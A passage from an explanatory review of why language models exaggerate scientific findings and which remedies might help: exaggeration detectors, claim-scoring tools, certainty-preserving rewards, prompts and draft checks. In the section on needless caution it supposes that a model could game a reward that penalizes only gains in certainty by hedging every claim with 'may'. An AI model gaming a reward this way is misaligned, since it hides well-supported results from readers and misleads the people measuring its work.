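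A developer would first need software to find the exaggerated releases. Ordinary fact-checking software sorts claims into true and false. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that this misses the subtle changes common in science journalism. For example, "Weekly gardening lowers the rate of falls" may well be true, and a fact-checker might cite the gardening paper to support it. Wright proposes finding two texts that report the same information, then measuring how it changed between them.

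Wright and Augenstein built a detector that compares the main claim of a press release with that of the paper's abstract. It puts both claims into a template ("Scientists claim", "Reporters claim", "The reporters claims are") and has a language model predict the missing last word. Words such as "mistaken" and "naive" count towards exaggeration, "preliminary" towards understatement, and "following" towards a match. They also trained the model to grade single sentences by causal strength, a task with far more labelled examples.

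The detector learned from only 100 labelled pairs of claims. Its recall, the share of each kind of pair it found, averaged 48% across the three labels (exaggerated, same and understated). Its precision, the share of its labels that were right, also averaged 48%. A model trained in the standard way had an average recall of 33%, no better than guessing.

Even a filter this inaccurate could help a little. If 220 of 1,000 releases are exaggerated, and the detector's averages hold for exaggerated releases, the filter would remove about 106 of them, along with about 115 others. The share of releases that are exaggerated would fall from 22% to 15%. Newer models would probably do better, since the judge that Belem and colleagues used caught 91 of 100 artificial increases in certainty. But a filter that checks only causal strength or certainty would miss a release that left out a caveat or the word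 "mice".

Overstatement within a paper needs a different tool. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of it. One model finds the relevant evidence, and another scores each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated) and explains the score. In a demonstration using a paper on how a language model represents sentences, a claim reworded to say "formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper offered only experiments and observations. The score was 0.1 when the claim was reworded to call the effect "one of several dynamics".

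Eight language models scored 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers, sometimes guided by a peer reviewer's comments, and these scores were used to train and test the tool. The best version of the tool reached an agreement of 0.58 with the average scores, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for the best general-purpose models. These results mostly show agreement with other models, although two people who rated 30 of the claims agreed fairly well with the models' scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62).

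A developer could use such scores to give overstated abstracts less weight in training, or to make a chatbot rely on a paper's results instead of its abstract. But James and colleagues tested the tool only on machine-learning papers and warn that it may need adapting for other fields. They intend a high score to prompt a person to look more closely at a paper, not to justify rejecting it.

### Press releases as example answers

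Press releases can also be used in post-training. Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Science Journalists*, trained two small models to interview researchers and help them explain their work to the public. They started with about 41,000 pairs of papers and releases, had an AI judge score the releases in the training portion for accessible language, scientific context and societal impact, and kept about 18,000 pairs. They treated these releases as "ground truth for effective communication" but describe no check on whether the releases were faithful to the papers.

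Selecting for societal impact might even favour exaggeration. A release that says a mouse study could change how doctors treat dementia may well score higher than one that says it is too early to tell. Running an exaggeration detector on both the releases the team kept and those it discarded would show whether this happened.

The design limits the damage because the models learned to ask questions, not to write releases. Another model turned each paper and release into an imaginary interview, and the trained models learned only the journalist's side. Further training favoured follow-up questions and questions about societal impact, which could still prompt a researcher to overclaim. Nine doctoral students wrote lay summaries after talking to one of the models, and most preferred it to a general-purpose chatbot. The evaluation did not measure whether their summaries claimed more than their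 papers did.

If a developer used the same 18,000 pairs to train a model to write releases, the example answers would include any exaggeration in those pairs, and cleaning the pretraining text would not remove it.

### Text that models have already edited

Newer text is a less reliable record of how people write. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs by December 2025. The figure for all of 2025 was 77%, up from 19% in 2023.

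They tracked 379 words that became unusually common after chatbots arrived. For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 and compared the projection with actual use. The word "these", for example, was projected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. The 17-point excess came from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise not have contained the word. Even if a model always added "these" to such abstracts, it must have helped with at least 17/67 of all abstracts, or about 25%. Combining many words gave a higher estimate, 68% of abstracts.

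These figures don't show how much of each paper a model wrote. A paper counts if any part of it shows signs of help, and that help may have been only translation or polishing. Some authors may also have picked up chatbots' vocabulary. But even polishing can change "may be" to "is". Passages from discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, were also about twice as likely to show signs of help as passages of the same length from methods sections (68% against 32%).

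A habit of exaggeration that began in post-training can now reach the next model through its pretraining text, so cleaning that text could help even if amplification was the original cause. A developer could use only text from before 2023, but the model would then miss years of research. Exaggeration also becomes harder to measure, because when researchers compare a chatbot's summary with a new abstract, models may have worded both.

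### Rewarding faithful rewrites

Belem and colleagues suggest training models on example rewrites that preserve certainty, or using preferences and rewards that penalize changes in certainty. If current rewards favour bold wording, this would correct the cause directly. It could also counteract an inherited habit, since in the earlier calculation a penalty equal to β cut the rate of exaggeration from 33% to 16%. But if the exaggeration comes mainly from the papers being summarized, the same reward would teach a model to copy overstated abstracts and penalize it for toning them down.

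No one appears to have tested this kind of training. The closest tested methods teach models to express their own confidence. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) found in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* that training a model on answers labelled with its own confidence led to well-calibrated hedges, particularly in answers that made a single claim.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, had each model answer thousands of trivia questions ten times. They measured the model's confidence in an answer by the share of its other answers that did not contradict it, then added a matching hedge, such as "certain" for more than 90% or "possible" for about half. They then trained the model on its own hedged answers.

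The main measure is 1 when the hedges match the model's confidence perfectly and 0.5 when they are unrelated to it. Three models scored 0.52 to 0.53 before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after the more successful version of the training. Asking the untrained models to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59. The improvement from training carried over to two other sets of questions. Training lowered the largest model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

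A summary should instead convey how confident the author is. Suppose a model summarizes the gardening press release ten times and changes "may have lowered" to "lowered" every time. The summaries don't contradict each other, so this method would label the exaggerated claim "certain". A model might also be sure that smoking causes cancer and still have to report that one small study only "suggests" it.

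Eikema and colleagues' method might work for summaries if the hedge in each training example matched the source's certainty instead of the model's. Their results suggest that a model can learn to fit its wording to a level of confidence, but they didn't test whether it can do this with an author's confidence.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, give some reason for doubt. They gave nine models simulated predictions, each made up of 100 probabilities, and asked the models to pick phrases such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain" to describe them. The models usually picked the same phrase for the same numbers, but they didn't reliably pick stronger phrases for higher numbers. They were also worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was. Giving them the key statistics directly didn't solve the problem, so the difficulty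 seems to be in choosing the words. An author's "may" should be easier to preserve than a number is to put into words, because the model can copy it. But a summary for patients often has to replace phrases such as "difficult to exclude" with simpler ones.

### What instructions can do

People who use chatbots can't retrain them, but they can ask for a faithful summary. That request may be enough if the model learned both careful and careless styles from people, but it is less likely to work if post-training made confident wording much more probable. If it works, that doesn't show which explanation is right, because an instruction could offset exaggeration from either source. An instruction only to match the text also won't correct exaggeration in the paper itself.

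Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average share of outputs that changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The first two instructions made changes less frequent, but the remaining changes still tended to increase certainty. Only the third made increases and decreases roughly equally common.

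Before the instructions, 39.7% of news rewrites gained certainty and 24.6% lost it. If the 41.9% that still changed after the instructions were split evenly, about 21% gained certainty and 21% lost it, so the instructions would have nearly halved the gains but only slightly reduced the losses. The models' average rate of gains would also be below 23.9%, the highest rate possible for the human news. Part of the models' apparent excess over journalists may therefore depend on how people phrase the request.

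Peters and Chin-Yee got the opposite result when they told models "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with the plain prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). On the medical abstracts, the rate rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek and from 65% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o, but it fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired, as telling people "don't think of a pink elephant" does. But "Do not hallucinate" is also a prohibition, and it didn't have this effect on certainty.

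The difference in wording and measures may be a better explanation. Belem's third instruction named the property the judge scored. Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction to avoid inaccuracies didn't mention tense, which largely determined their scores, and a summary can use the present tense and still be accurate in other ways. The instruction may also have led models to write fuller summaries, giving them more chances to include a present-tense conclusion. In the earlier example, where the tense of each conclusion is chosen independently, going from five conclusions to seven would raise the share of generalized summaries from 67% to 79%. Trying both sets of instructions on the same papers and scoring the results with both measures would show which explanation is right.

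Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. That would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, but it could leave serious exaggeration in place. "Weekly gardening lowered the rate of falls" is in the past tense and still presents the abstract's association as causal. It would be more useful to instruct the model to preserve the strength of causal claims, the level of certainty, the population studied and any caveats.

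Their advice to use Claude and a temperature of 0 is also hard to generalize, since Belem's results on certainty support neither choice. Anyone choosing a model or setting should test it on the kind of summary they need.

### Checking the draft against its source

A check on the finished draft can be used however the model acquired the habit. Belem and colleagues propose generating several rewrites and rejecting those that change the source's certainty, but they haven't tested this. If each rewrite had an independent 41.9% chance of changing the certainty, all four rewrites in a batch would change it only about 3% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because if one rewrite changes a sentence's certainty, other rewrites of that sentence probably will too.

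The checker also makes mistakes. When Belem's judge compared news rewrites with their sources in both orders, it gave conflicting answers for 10–18% of the pairs, depending on which model had written the rewrite. A stronger model reviewed the judge's reasoning but couldn't settle about a third of the conflicts. A developer could send such cases to a person or keep the source's wording.

Checking a whole summary is harder because the checker must first match each claim to a passage in the source. It would also need to compare causal strength, scope and caveats, because a summary can keep the abstract's certainty and still apply a mouse study to people. To catch spin, it would have to compare the abstract with the paper's results, as RIGOURATE does. If developers use one checker to select drafts, they should use people or a different checker to measure the improvement, or they will miss errors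 the first one tends to overlook.

### When caution hides a result

A model could easily satisfy a reward that penalized only gains in certainty by putting "may" in front of every claim. Belem and colleagues warn that lowering certainty can obscure well-supported conclusions. In one of their examples, a paper reported that bleeding made 4.7% of patients stop taking one blood thinner and 1.7% stop taking the comparison treatment. A model wrote only that "significantly more patients" had stopped, which their judge scored as less certain. The summary is true but omits how common the harm was.

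Instructions don't solve this problem. About a fifth of the news rewrites still lost certainty after all three instructions, if the split between gains and losses was even. Gains and losses may cancel out on average, but a patient who reads a needlessly doubtful account of an effective drug isn't helped when someone else reads an overconfident one. Needless hedges could also lead people to ignore good evidence. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people rarely relied on hedged answers.

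Peters and Chin-Yee report that models narrowed claims far less often than they broadened them, but few of the medical abstracts in the study could be narrowed. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 26 of the 80 abstracts that could be broadened (33%) and narrowed seven of the 20 that could be narrowed (35%). A remedy that pushed this model towards narrower claims could do more harm than good.

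Training and checking should therefore penalize both overstatement and understatement, though not always equally. Inventing a benefit may be the worse error in a summary of an early drug trial, while hiding a harm may be worse in a safety warning.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, label or down-weight exaggerated releases | Inheritance | Untested; the detector by Wright and Augenstein averaged 48% precision and recall |
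| Score a paper's claims against its own evidence | The source paper | James and colleagues report moderate agreement with scores from other models, on machine-learning papers only |
| Reward rewrites that keep the source's certainty | Amplification; could also offset inheritance | Proposed by Belem and colleagues; untested |
| Train models to express their own confidence | None of the three directly | Eikema and colleagues raised faithfulness from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 on trivia questions; untested on summaries |
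| Ask for the source's meaning and certainty | Inheritance or amplification | Belem and colleagues cut distortion in news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9% |
| Ask the model to avoid inaccuracies | Inheritance or amplification | Peters and Chin-Yee found 1.90 times the odds of a generalized conclusion |
| Require the past tense | Inheritance or amplification, but only for tense | Proposed by Peters and Chin-Yee; untested |
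| Check drafts against the source | Inheritance or amplification; also the source paper if the check includes its results | Proposed by Belem and colleagues; untested |
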